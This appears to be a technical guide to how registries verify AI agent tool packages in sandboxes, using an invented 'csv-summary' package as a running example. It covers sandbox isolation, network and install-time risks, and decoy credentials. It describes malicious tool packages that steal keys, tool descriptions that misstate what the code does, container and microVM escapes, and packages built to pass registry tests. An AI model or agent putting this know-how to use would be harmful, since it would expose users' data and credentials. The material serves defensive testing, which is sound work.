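# Sandboxed verification of AI agent tool packages: what installation, import, smoke and unit tests can and cannot establish

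## Tool packages and the four tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to read a file, query a database or send an email. A tool is a function that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a call to it. The model supplies the arguments, and the program returns the results to the model. A tool package is a distributable bundle that gives an agent one or more tools. It contains the code, the tool descriptions given to the model, and a manifest, which is a file that lists the package's name, version, tools, entry points, dependencies and permissions.

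Developers publish thousands of these packages, and people and agents find them through registries, which are services that list packages and help install them. Some registries automatically run each submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach and can record what it does, and then mark the packages that pass as "verified". Verification here means running a package and checking the outcome, not mathematical proof, so the value of the mark depends on what the registry checks.

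### How an agent chooses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a model uses them. The client, which is the software around the model, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. The model picks a tool from that list, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the model's arguments, and the result goes back to the model.

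The model's choice of tool does not depend on the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model cannot inspect the implementation while it plans, and that MCP has no built-in way to check that a description is accurate.

Small details of a tool's text can decide which code runs. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) used a collection of 367,174 tools, in which 169 tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. They gave five models the same requests and offered candidate tools that differed in a single field. When they renamed one tool's recipient parameter from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool in only 1 to 10% of two-way comparisons. When they renamed it to `receiver`, the figure was 35 to 51%, close to chance. The models also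 took account of what the tools could do, since all five chose the right tool when only one schema could accept a CC recipient the user had requested. The text that gets a package chosen may not match the code that then runs, and testing the code leaves the text unchecked unless someone compares the two.

### Kinds of tool package

The simplest kind of tool package is an ordinary Python or npm package (PyPI and npm are the main public repositories for Python and JavaScript). The agent's software loads this library of functions and presents some of them to the model as tools.

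Users often install a local MCP server from the same repositories, but it runs as a separate program and communicates with the agent through the protocol. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer and the agent reaches it over the network, so a registry has nothing to install. The registry can call the tools and inspect the replies, but it cannot obtain the code, which the operator can replace between calls.

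An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts that the agent may run. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, `SKILL.md`, with a name, a description of at most 1,024 characters and the instructions, so a skill may contain no function for a tester to call. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, the full instructions once it decides to use the skill, and scripts only when it needs them. A tester can run the scripts like any other program, but can observe the effect of the instructions only by giving them to an agent and watching what it does.

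These kinds can also be packaged together. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, published on 6 August with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, that puts skills and MCP servers into one installable folder. The manifest is deliberately minimal. The Agent Plugins specification allows ten top-level fields, and none of them covers permissions or dependencies. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, lists permissions, sandboxing and trust among the matters the format leaves to each client. To compare what a plugin does with what its author declared, a registry would have to ask for that declaration separately.

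### An example package

The package `csv-summary` is invented, and it will serve as the running example. It is an ordinary Python package for CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text, and it has two tools: `describe` lists a file's columns, and `column_mean` averages one column. Its manifest reads:

```yaml
name: csv-summary
version: 1.0.0
tools:
  - name: describe
    description: List the columns of a CSV file.
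    entry_point: csv_summary.tools:describe
  - name: column_mean
    description: Return the average of one column of a CSV file.
    entry_point: csv_summary.tools:column_mean
dependencies:
  - pandas>=2.2
permissions:
  files: read
  network: none
```

An entry point is where a tool's code starts running, written here as a module name, a colon and the name of a function in that module. The dependency line accepts version 2.2 or later of pandas, a library for handling tables. The author declares the permissions, but they have no effect unless other software enforces them.

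Real packages look much like this. Pkg Stats' *agentnode-cli* reproduces the README for the command-line tool of a registry called AgentNode. The README shows a CSV package being installed that has four tools, one of them also named `describe`.

### From publication to installation

The developer of `csv-summary` uploads it to PyPI, then submits it to one or more tool registries, whose procedures vary considerably. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official registry for MCP servers, which is still in preview. It stores metadata but no code, and each entry points to a package on npm or PyPI or to a remote server's address. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* explains that the publisher of an npm package adds the server's registry name to the package, so that the registry can match the package to its entry, and logs in with the account that owns the name. This procedure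 establishes who published the entry. The registry leaves security scanning of the code to the package repositories and to the marketplaces that build on its data.

A registry that tests packages goes further: it downloads each one, runs it in a sandbox, records the outcome and lists the package with its mark. The *Verified Directory* at cache-directory.pages.dev describes one such procedure. The directory starts an isolated container with no production credentials and runs the exact install command from the entry's page. A test agent then tries the tool on a suite of prompts, and the directory checks network traffic, file writes and access to environment variables for anything unexplained. This is more a plan than a track record, because the directory lists no verified entries yet and describes its sweep of the catalogue as in progress.

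Suppose `csv-summary` passes and a registry lists it. A user then asks an agent for the average of a column of sales figures, and the agent has no tool for the job. AgentNode's software kit lets the agent look for one itself, with tools for searching the registry, installing a package, or doing both in one step (`agentnode_acquire`). The default minimum trust level is "verified". At that setting, a program checks for the mark, and a package can pass this check without anyone having asked what the tests covered.

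Once installed on the user's machine, the code normally runs with the permissions of the account that runs the agent. `csv-summary` can then open any file that the user can open and use the network, whatever its manifest declares. Wiz's *Research Briefing* says that running a local MCP server, like running software from any package manager, means running arbitrary code on your machine. Some clients limit this access slightly. The current AgentNode kit runs each tool in a separate process by default, whereas an earlier release from AgentNode ran its more trusted packages inside the agent's own process. A separate process keeps the tool out of the agent's memory and prevents a crash in the tool from crashing the agent, but on its own it does not restrict access to the user's files. The Agent Plugins specification similarly warns that its rules on file paths do not sandbox the processes a plugin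 starts.

The other safeguard is user consent. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the exact command, untruncated, and wait for approval. For a package like `csv-summary`, that command would be one short line containing the package's name, so the user would learn little about the code from reading it.

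A remote server's code, by contrast, runs on the operator's machine with the operator's permissions, and the user's exposure lies in the data and credentials the agent sends.

### The four tests

A registry can put `csv-summary` through four tests, usually in this order.

- An installation test checks that an installer can fetch and build the package and its dependencies and place them in a clean environment.
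- An import test checks that the package's code loads and that its declared entry points exist.
- A smoke test checks that the package starts and answers one or a few simple calls.
- A unit test checks that a function returns a specified result for a specified input.

For `csv-summary`, an installation test would install the package and pandas in an empty container, and an import test would load `csv_summary.tools` in Python and check that both functions are there. A smoke test might call `describe` on a small file and pass if the reply is not an error. A unit test would call `column_mean` on a column containing 2, 4 and 6 and pass only if the result is 4. Only the unit test requires someone to know the right answer in advance, which is a large part of why registries find the other three easier to run on packages they have never seen.

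### What a pass amounts to

A pass on any of the four tests means that these exact bytes, in this environment, on these inputs, at this time, produced this outcome. For example, the registry might record that version 1.0.0 of `csv-summary`, with a given digest (a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact bytes), ran with pandas 2.2.3 on Python 3.12 in a Linux container without network access on 3 November 2026. Given a three-row file, `describe` returned the file's three column names. Concluding from this record that "`csv-summary` works" may be reasonable, but it goes beyond what the registry observed.

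The bytes have to include the dependencies. The manifest accepts any pandas from 2.2 onwards, so two users who install the identical `csv-summary` a month apart may run different code.

The environment can strongly affect whether a package starts. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a security study of MCP servers, tried to start 7,222 local open-source ones. Of the Python servers, 86.3% started, compared with 72.7% of those for Node (which runs JavaScript outside a browser), 23.5% of those for Go and 11.9% of those for Rust. The setup probably suited Python and JavaScript but lacked what many of the other servers needed, since it is unlikely that almost nine in ten of the Rust servers were broken. If so, a good share of those failures were due to the environment as much as to the packages.

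A three-row file that a tester made up is a poor sample of the files people have. The test result also covers only what the sandbox recorded. If the sandbox recorded the tool's reply but did not record network traffic, a pass does not show what the tool sent out.

The date of a test result matters most for remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers repeatedly in July 2026 and confirmed 464 in one run. Three days later, 193 of those (41.6%) were absent. The study attributes this to turnover, but a briefly unreachable server would look the same from outside. The protocol also allows a server that stays up to change its list of tools. An undated pass is therefore close to useless for a remote server and incomplete for a local package.

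### Three ways to fail a user

Tool packages are often broken, meaning that they do not install, do not start, or return an error when called. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a survey of 1,520 servers on Smithery, an MCP registry, with data labelled February 2025. Its pipeline could connect to 627 of them, and a model that tried every tool on those 627 with realistic inputs found at least one working tool on 416. The number of unreachable servers overstates the breakage, because it includes servers that needed a paid account or a particular key. The drop from 627 to 416 is stronger evidence of broken tools. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues 133 issues in the way servers define, configure and connect their tools, 63 of which arose in calling or executing a tool.

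A package can also install, start and reply promptly but still be wrong or unsafe, because its reply is false or the tool does something its description doesn't mention. Shi and colleagues measured part of this problem. They count a tool as inconsistent if its function differs from the one described, or if running it has effects that the description omits. Using an automated check that relies on a language model's judgement, they estimated that 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers were inconsistent, most often because the description claimed too much. One of their examples is a weather tool that also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics event. Its forecast may still be correct, and the developer may have meant no harm, since code can change without the description being updated.

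A package may also be malicious, meaning that its author built it to steal, damage or mislead. Auditors have already found malicious skills in public registries. A malicious package can behave just like a careless one. For example, a file-search tool might upload every query to a remote server because its developer wants to steal data or because they want usage statistics. The distinction matters for testing because a malicious author can study the tests and design the package to pass them.

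Developers designed the four tests mainly to catch broken packages, and the tests do this well. A registry can detect a missing dependency, a missing function or a crash without knowing what the tool is for. Unit tests also catch wrong answers where someone has specified the right ones in advance. None of the four tests checks for malicious intent, and an attacker also wants a package that installs cleanly, loads and responds to calls, because users would abandon one that didn't.

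## Setting up the sandbox

All four tests run code that nobody at the registry has read. The sandbox therefore has to prevent a malicious or carelessly written package from damaging the registry's machines or reaching its secrets. It also has to record which files the package opened, which programs it started and which addresses it tried to contact.

A pipeline that keeps only the exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure) still contains the package but discards the sandbox's record of what it did. Suppose a later version of `csv-summary` also looks for the user's cloud keys and tries to upload them. In a sandbox without network access, the upload fails, the code ignores the error, `describe` returns the right column names, and the program exits with 0, meaning success. The registry then marks the package as verified, and users run it on machines that do have network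 access.

OpenSSF's *Package Analysis* is an open-source system that runs packages newly uploaded to public repositories. It records each package's system calls and network packets to find out which files the package accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs.

The package must not be able to edit the log, because it could then delete traces of its own activity. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute built for testing AI agents, keeps the controlling program outside the sandbox and sends commands in. A registry can do the same and collect its logs outside the sandbox too.

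### What separates the package from the host

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes or send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A Linux container relies on the host's kernel to isolate the package. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, describe three mechanisms for this. Namespaces give the package its own view of processes and network interfaces, control groups (cgroups) cap its processor time and memory, and a filter blocks chosen system calls. Containers add little overhead and run almost any Linux package, although each extra call the filter blocks may break a legitimate program. Because the host kernel enforces all these limits, one exploitable bug in it can undo them. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch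 Arrives*, reports such a bug, which let an ordinary process in a container take full control of the host. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) covers three that attackers could exploit through custom mount settings, including settings in a container's build file. A registry is less exposed to those three if it writes its own container settings and never builds containers from submitters' build files.

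A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the sandboxed code and the host kernel. The best-known one is gVisor. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, it handles every system call in its own code and passes none directly to the host kernel, so an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host kernel. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports slower system calls, file operations and networking, but no slowdown for pure calculation. gVisor's *Applications* lists what does not work, including mounting disk devices from inside the sandbox and most custom hardware other than Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs.

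*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) found that these gaps caused few test failures. Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 software test cases both in gVisor and in plain containers. The pass rate was 86.78% in plain containers and 85.18% in gVisor, rising to 86.91% in gVisor after the engineers fixed the incompatibilities they found. So about 13% failed even without gVisor, because of unreliable tests, incomplete build environments or faulty datasets. A registry with only the gVisor results could easily blame the sandbox for those failures, or blame the package for a failure that gVisor caused. The Tencent engineers settle such cases by rerunning them in a plain container. A registry can't safely do that with a stranger's code, but it could rerun the failures in a microVM.

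A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own guest kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps apart from the host. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run microVMs, starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per container. Packages can use all the features of the guest kernel, but not hardware that the microVM leaves out. AWS said at Firecracker's launch that it did not support graphics or accelerators, so a package that needed a GPU would fail there. Tan, Liu and Chen say that microVMs also need bare-metal hosts (whole physical machines), while gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines.

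Virtualisation is a stronger boundary than a container, but it has failed too. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) describes a roughly 18-year-old flaw in how the host kernel handles network packets from a guest. A researcher used it to run code with full privileges on their own Firecracker host. The advisory lists code sandbox platforms among those for which the flaw is especially relevant. The attack goes through the guest's virtual network card, so a test stage without one is not exposed to this flaw.

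WebAssembly, by contrast, is a portable instruction format whose programs start with no access to the host. Its system interface, WASI, then grants them specific files or variables. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a testing system that uses WebAssembly. SandScope opens one data directory, passes in selected environment variables and denies or mediates network access by default. Such narrow permissions are easy to state and reproduce, but packages are harder to run because someone has to compile each one to WebAssembly or write an adapter for it. `csv-summary` is a few lines of Python, but pandas contains compiled code that would need a WebAssembly build. SandScope therefore also runs unmodified MCP servers natively, and its developers advise putting those in a container or similar sandbox.

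For a registry that accepts packages from anyone, a sensible default is gVisor or a microVM on a host that holds no production credentials. Neither one by itself restricts what the package can reach over the network, so a package in a microVM with an open connection can upload any data it can read, even if the host stays protected.

### Image, user, files and limits

The image is the stored file system from which a sandbox starts. A strict registry gives every package a fresh copy of a minimal image, identified by its digest, and deletes the copy afterwards. If the registry reuses sandboxes or includes popular libraries in the image, `csv-summary` could pass even if its manifest omits pandas, because pandas is already installed. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, use a prebuilt image with common runtime environments to start MCP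 servers quickly, and reset it after harmful requests. A prebuilt image is also fine for testing packages, as long as it contains the language runtimes and not the libraries a package should declare. A package that compiles part of its own code will fail if the image has no compiler, but that failure is weak evidence against the package.

The package should run as an unprivileged user. CNCF recommends this, along with user namespaces that keep the host's root (administrator) account out of the container. A package that passes its tests as root may still fail for an ordinary user, who may be unable to write where root can. However, a package that legitimately installs system software may fail without root access. Running as an unprivileged user limits what an attacker can do but doesn't prevent every attack, since exploiting the flaw Whittaker reports required no special privileges.

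The strict setting for files is a read-only file system with a small temporary area for writing. Documentation on pkg.go.dev for one package-testing sandbox shows this arrangement, with writable areas only where a package needs them. A write anywhere else fails visibly. With a loose setting, the write succeeds, and the registry can detect it only by logging writes or comparing the file system before and after. The strict setting also blocks some harmless behaviour, such as a package saving a cache in the user's home directory.

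gVisor's quick-test command, `runsc do`, lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system by default. A package tested this way can't alter the registry's files, but it can read any keys stored there.

Limits on processor time, memory and running time protect the other tests as well as the host. Without them, one runaway package slows the other tests, so their results depend on what else was running at the time. The host has to enforce these limits because gVisor does not enforce them inside the sandbox.

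If the limits are too tight, legitimate packages fail. Tan, Liu and Chen warn that Python programs may detect a different number of processors from their quota. A program that detects 64 processors and starts 64 workers on a quota of two may run out of time or memory for that reason alone. Slower system calls can also expose timing faults. One Android build often failed in gVisor because one part of it deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build failed in five of seven runs in a plain container, so gVisor had made an existing fault more frequent. The registry should record "ran out of time" and "ran out of memory" separately from "returned an error". If a run times out, the registry should repeat it before failing the package.

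### Network access

Without network access, a package can't send data out or download more code. If `csv-summary` passes, these calls needed no connection, as its manifest declares. A weather tool will fail even if it is well written, and its failure will look the same as one caused by a real fault.

A blocked connection attempt is still useful evidence if it is logged. SandScope can record denied connections by host and port, and in one case this revealed a tool trying to contact an outside host when nothing in its metadata suggested network use. The log records the destination but not what the package would have sent, because the connection was blocked before any message went out.

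An open network is closest to what users have, and it allows tools that depend on outside services to pass. But it lets the package send out anything in the sandbox, fetch code that the digest doesn't cover, attack other machines from the registry's address, or take actions with real effects, such as sending an email. Test results also depend on the outside service, so a failure may only mean that the service was down.

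A recording proxy is a middle course. It relays the package's traffic to the outside, keeps a log and can refuse any destination that is not on a list. Zhang and colleagues put such an interceptor in their sandbox to record outgoing web requests, including the parameters that tools passed to outside services. Proxies have several gaps:

- Most web traffic is encrypted. The proxy sees the destination but not the contents, unless the sandbox trusts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt them, and some programs reject such certificates.
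- A program can ignore its proxy settings, so a firewall has to block every direct route. That includes lookups of domain names, since a program can hide data in the names it looks up.
- An approved destination can itself receive stolen data. A code-hosting site, for example, accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

The registry can instead supply a mocked service, which returns prepared replies. Nothing leaves the sandbox, and each run gets the same answers. A pass then shows only that the package works with the mock, which may be out of date or lack a feature the package uses. Mocks also take work to build. Zhang and colleagues integrated only ten MCP servers and still had to set up real services and data for many of them, leaving simulated replies to future work. A registry with thousands of packages could probably build mocks for only a few popular services.

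A workable policy is to run every package without a network first, then rerun the packages that declare network access, using a proxy or a mock. The registry should publish the two results separately, because passing a test behind a proxy doesn't show what the package would have sent to an unlisted destination.

### Why installation needs its own network rule

Installation needs a network connection more often than the other stages, because the installer has to fetch the package and its dependencies. The installer may also run the package's own code, since some packages come with build or setup scripts. A sandbox can limit where the installer connects. Arrange Act Assert's *How sandbox runs risky installs in a throwaway container* describes a tool that lets npm installations reach the project's files and the npm registry but not the user's credentials or the rest of the internet.

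A test pipeline can go further and split the work into three stages:

1. Download the package and its dependencies from a read-only mirror of PyPI, accepting only prebuilt files so that no setup script runs. In pip, Python's installer, the option is `--only-binary=:all:`.
2. Disconnect the network and install from the downloaded files. The pip option `--no-index` stops it from looking online.
3. Run the import, smoke and unit tests, still disconnected.

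The registry can then compute a digest of every downloaded file before any of the code runs. If a package fails in the second stage because it tries to download something else, such as a browser or a language model, it depends on files that the digests don't cover. This isn't necessarily malicious, but someone should find out what the package downloads. Packages without prebuilt files need an extra build step, also without network access, with their build tools downloaded beforehand.

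Local copies also improve reliability. Tan, Liu and Chen recommend filling the dependency cache for Maven, a Java build tool, before a run starts, because downloads can time out or be refused partway through. But a cache that nobody refreshes will supply old versions, so the registry should log the version it actually installed.

### Decoy credentials and logs

Decoy credentials are fake keys that a tester places where real ones would normally be. Without them, a malicious package that searches for keys finds none and looks much like a harmless one. Real keys would make the test more realistic, but the risk of theft would be far too high.

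SandScope plants a different marked value in environment variables, files and tool-call arguments, so a value that appears in the output can be traced to its source. The source matters because a tool may properly repeat an argument in an error message, but it rarely has a good reason to return an environment variable containing a key. Tan, Hao and colleagues search for the values as written and in a few simple encodings. They stress that finding nothing does not prove that nothing leaked, since the search would miss encrypted or compressed values.

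What the registry can detect depends on where the decoy is placed. Opening a decoy file requires a system call, which can be logged. Reading an environment variable usually doesn't, because the value is already in the program's memory, so the registry can detect the read only if the value later appears in output or network traffic. Opening the file is weak evidence by itself, since a search tool might open every file it can. An attempt to send the file's contents is far stronger evidence.

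Logs should cover processes, files and connections. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how to stream every system call to a monitoring program outside the sandbox. With such logs, the registry can state that it saw no unexpected program, file or connection during the run. Importing pandas alone opens hundreds of files, so the logs need a baseline. A run that only imports pandas shows which entries to subtract.

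Recording a package's behaviour can weaken containment. OpenSSF's analyser runs its gVisor sandbox inside an outer container that needs privileged mode, which removes most of that container's protection. Containment then depends almost entirely on the gVisor sandbox.

### A configuration for `csv-summary`

The format below is invented, and container tools have equivalents for nearly every line.

```yaml
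image: python-3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
runtime: gvisor
user: 10001
new_privileges: forbidden
root_filesystem: read-only
package_files: {download: writable, later: read-only}
install_folder: {install: writable, test: read-only}
temporary_folder: 64 MB
input: /data/sample.csv, read-only
processors: 1
memory: 1 GB
time_limit: 60 s per stage
network: {download: pypi-mirror, install: none, test: none}
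decoys: [environment variable, file in home folder]
log: [process starts, file opens, connection attempts]
log_destination: outside the sandbox
```

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| `image` | It contains Python but not pandas, so a missing dependency shows up. The digest lets others repeat the run. |
| `runtime` | The package needs no special hardware, and gVisor keeps it off the host kernel. |
| `user` | An ordinary account matches how most people will run the tool. |
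| `new_privileges` | The package cannot gain extra rights by starting another program. |
| `root_filesystem` | Unexpected writes fail instead of passing unnoticed. |
| `package_files` | Installation uses exactly the files that the registry downloaded and hashed. |
| `install_folder` | The installer must write here, but the tools have no reason to change their own code. |
| `temporary_folder` | Libraries often need some scratch space, and the cap stops them from filling the disk. |
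| `input` | The manifest asks only to read files, so the tools get one file and cannot alter it. |
| `processors` | Averaging a small column needs no more, and other tests keep their share. |
| `memory` | This leaves ample room for pandas and a small table. |
| `time_limit` | Of the SandScope scans that succeeded, 95% finished within about 24 seconds, so a minute leaves a margin. |
| `network` | Only the download needs a connection. Any later attempt contradicts the manifest's `network: none`. |
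| `decoys` | Each holds a different value, so a leak can be traced to its source. |
| `log` | These entries show behaviour that a correct reply would not reveal. |
| `log_destination` | The package cannot edit the record of its own run. |

A weather tool could use the same file with two changes. The network setting for tests would become a recording proxy that allows requests to the weather service's address, and the input would be a place name instead of a CSV file.

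## Installation and import tests

To install `csv-summary`, pip selects versions, downloads files, checks their digests, builds any package that has no prebuilt file and installs the results. npm does much the same for JavaScript packages and may also run install scripts, which are commands supplied by a package's author to run on the user's machine.

An installation test passes if this sequence finishes. However, the package's own code can start running before the sequence finishes, and from then on it can change the environment in which the registry is testing it.

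### Choosing and downloading files

The manifest of `csv-summary` names one dependency, pandas 2.2 or later, but pandas has its own dependencies. The installer has to find a set of versions that satisfies every package, which is called dependency resolution. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains that this is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time needed grows extremely fast with the number of packages. pip tries the newest version that fits, reads its requirements, and goes back to try another if two requirements conflict. pip's *Dependency Resolution* says this backtracking can make pip download several versions of one package. Repeated downloads in the log don't necessarily indicate a fault, but a long search may exceed the sandbox's time limit.

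pip can run package code during dependency resolution, while it is still choosing which versions to install. Python packages come either as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that list their dependencies in a text file, or as source distributions, which pip has to build. pip may have to start building a source distribution to find out what it depends on, so it can run code from a version that it never installs. The command `pip download`, which installs nothing, can also run package code this way.

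Some downloads fail for reasons unrelated to the package. *Announcement* (2026), the pip 26.2 release notice from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, warns that a new release may not be visible immediately because PyPI sets a ten-minute cache time on its listings. A registry that keeps pip's cache between runs and tests each upload as soon as it arrives could record "no matching distribution" for a package that exists. The `--refresh-package` option avoids this.

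A slow connection can also make test results misleading. According to *What's new in pip 25.2* (2025), pip resumes an interrupted download up to five times. npm's *Config* lists a default timeout of five minutes for each web request and a default of two retries. With a limit of 60 seconds per stage, the sandbox would stop npm before npm could report a stalled connection, and the log would show only that time ran out.

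pip then compares each file with a digest supplied by the package index. pip's *Secure installs* says that this guards against corrupted downloads but not against tampering, because the digest comes from the same remote source as the file. The stricter `--require-hashes` option uses digests that the user already holds. It applies to the whole installation, so every dependency needs an exact version and a digest. A registry has nothing to compare with on the first download, but it can record the digests then and require them in every later step. A match shows that the bytes haven't changed since the registry recorded them. They may have been malicious from the start.

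A lock file lists exact versions and digests, and can be long. InfoQ (2026) reports that the developer Simon Willison generated a 519-line one for two programs and their dependencies. pip can now install from a standard lock file, although PyPA's *Announcement* of pip 26.1 calls this support experimental.

### When a Python package's code first runs

Installing a wheel runs none of the package's code. *Build procedure*, part of the manual for the Python build tool scikit-build-core, describes installation as a simple unpack.

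Installing a source distribution runs code. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools the package requires, and requests the package's metadata. A program called the build backend then produces a wheel, which pip unpacks. The package's author chooses the backend and can add their own code to the build. The temporary environment, which the documentation calls "isolated", separates the build tools only from the user's other Python packages. Build code can still read the user's files and use the network unless a sandbox prevents it.

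Older packages keep their build instructions in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program. PyPA's *Announcement* (2025) of pip 25.3 says that pip has stopped calling this file directly to build a wheel. The change offers little protection, because the build backend that pip now uses for these packages still runs `setup.py`.

The manifest of `csv-summary` wouldn't mention the additional packages used as build tools, and a build backend can require more of them while it runs. Since pip 26.2, the ordinary constraints file, which limits the versions pip may choose, has no effect on build tools. To repeat a build exactly, a registry has to use the separate `--build-constraint` option.

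pip's default is still to build from source when it finds no suitable wheel. *A proposal for sdist build complexity signaling, providing user agency*, a thread on the Python packaging forum, describes the default as taking the newest suitable version and building it if it comes only as source. An older version with a wheel doesn't change that choice. pypackaging-native's *Unexpected from-source builds* says that pip's maintainers have agreed to use only wheels by default, but the highlights of pip 26.2 don't include that change.

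The default also makes some failures hard to interpret. If no wheel suits the machine, pip attempts a build, and the log may show a compiler error instead of the more useful message that no wheel exists. *Preventing unwanted attempts to build sdists*, another forum thread, lists several ways this can happen. In one, the author uploads the source distribution shortly before the wheel, and someone installs the package in between. A registry that tests packages as soon as they appear is unusually likely to do this.

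Unpacking a wheel has risks too. Debian's *Accepted python-pip 26.0+dfsg-1 (source) into unstable* (2026) lists a fix for a path-traversal flaw that could let a malicious wheel write files outside its intended folder. A wheel can also contain a `.pth` file. In Python 3.12, any line in that file that begins with `import` runs every time Python starts in the environment where the wheel is installed, even if nobody imports the package. A wheel's code may therefore first run when the tester starts Python for some other purpose.

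### Install scripts in npm packages

An npm package without install scripts resembles a wheel, because npm unpacks it and runs none of its code. A package with install scripts can run commands before, during and after installation, typically to compile a component or download a prebuilt one. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, even for indirect dependencies.

In July 2026, npm version 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and remote web addresses by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm added the Git rule because a Git dependency's configuration file could substitute another program for Git, even for users who had turned scripts off. The rule on scripts also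 covers packages that declare no script but contain a `binding.gyp` file, because npm used to compile those packages automatically.

If npm skips a script, the installation still succeeds. According to npm's documentation, install commands skip unapproved scripts silently and list the affected packages at the end. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes a stricter setting, `strict-allow-scripts`, that turns a skipped script into an error. Without it, a missing compiled component may go unnoticed until a program tries to load it, as the website software maker ApostropheCMS warns its users. Passing an npm installation test is therefore weaker evidence that a package is complete than it was before July, and more missing components are left for the import test to catch.

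The npm version matters especially for MCP servers because people often start them with `npx`, which downloads and runs a package in one command. With npm 12, `npx` skips install scripts unless the user names the package in `--allow-scripts`. ApostropheCMS says Node versions up to 26 come with npm 11, which still runs install scripts. A registry should record which npm version it used and preferably test packages that have install scripts with both npm 11 and npm 12. With either version, `npx` starts the server as soon as installation ends, so blocking the scripts delays the package's code by only a few seconds.

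### What an import runs

The module that contains the two tools in `csv-summary` is short:

```python
import pandas as pd

def describe(path):
    return list(pd.read_csv(path, nrows=0).columns)

def column_mean(path, column):
    return float(pd.read_csv(path)[column].mean())
```

When a program first imports this module, Python executes it from top to bottom. The first line loads pandas, and the two `def` statements create functions without running the code inside them. Any other statement at the top level would run too, so a module can read environment variables, write a file or open a connection before anyone calls a tool. JavaScript modules work the same way.

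A cautious tester might read the code before importing it. *Python packaging*, an essay on the weaknesses of Python's installation tools, argues that reading the code is a reliable safeguard only for wheels written purely in Python. If a wheel contains compiled code, as pandas wheels do, nobody can verify that the compiled code matches the source files supplied with it.

An import test for `csv-summary` could look like this:

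```python
import importlib
from pathlib import Path

module = importlib.import_module("csv_summary.tools")
assert Path(module.__file__).is_relative_to("/install")
for name in ("describe", "column_mean"):
    assert callable(getattr(module, name))
print("import test finished")
```

The last line prints a message because a module can end the whole program while it loads. If the module has `sys.exit(0)` at the top level, Python stops with the exit code for success before running any of the checks. The program that controls the sandbox should therefore check for the final message as well as the exit code. This catches accidental exits, but a malicious module could print the message itself.

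A pass shows that the module loaded and has two callable objects with the declared names. Either could still require the wrong arguments or fail on every call.

The test also provides little evidence about libraries that the package loads later. pandas needs another library, such as openpyxl, to read Excel files, and it doesn't look for that library until a program opens one. If `csv-summary` gained an Excel tool and its author forgot to declare openpyxl, the package would still install and import. Other packages try to import an optional library and continue without it if the import fails. If a manifest lists optional dependencies, the registry can run its tests once with them and once without.

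Developers also delay imports to make a package start faster. If the author moved `import pandas as pd` into the body of each function, the import test would pass on a machine without pandas, but the first call would fail. Python 3.15 adds a keyword, `lazy`, that makes imports easier to delay.

An import test may also miss an undeclared dependency because another package installs it. If `csv_summary.tools` imported numpy, a library for numerical work, without listing it in the manifest, the test would pass because pandas installs numpy. The package would break if pandas ever stopped doing so. npm's release notes recommend its "linked" installation layout for catching such dependencies in JavaScript. pip puts all packages in one shared folder, so for Python the registry has to compare the imports in the code with the manifest.

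Finally, Python may load the wrong package under the right name. It searches a list of folders and takes the first module that matches. If the tester runs the script from a folder that holds a copy of the package's source code, Python may load that copy, and the test passes even if the published wheel lacks the file. The check on `module.__file__` prevents this by requiring the module to come from the installation folder. Two packages can also contain modules with the same name, so that one overwrites the other during installation. The path check misses this because the overwritten file is still in the correct folder, but the registry can detect it by comparing the installed file's digest with the one listed in the wheel.

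### How many published MCP servers start

An import test suits a library whose manifest lists its functions. For a local MCP server, the manifest often contains only the command that starts it, and the tool names become available once it is running. Importing the server's main module may start the server and never finish. The closest equivalent to an import test is to start the server and complete the opening handshake, in which client and server agree on a protocol version.

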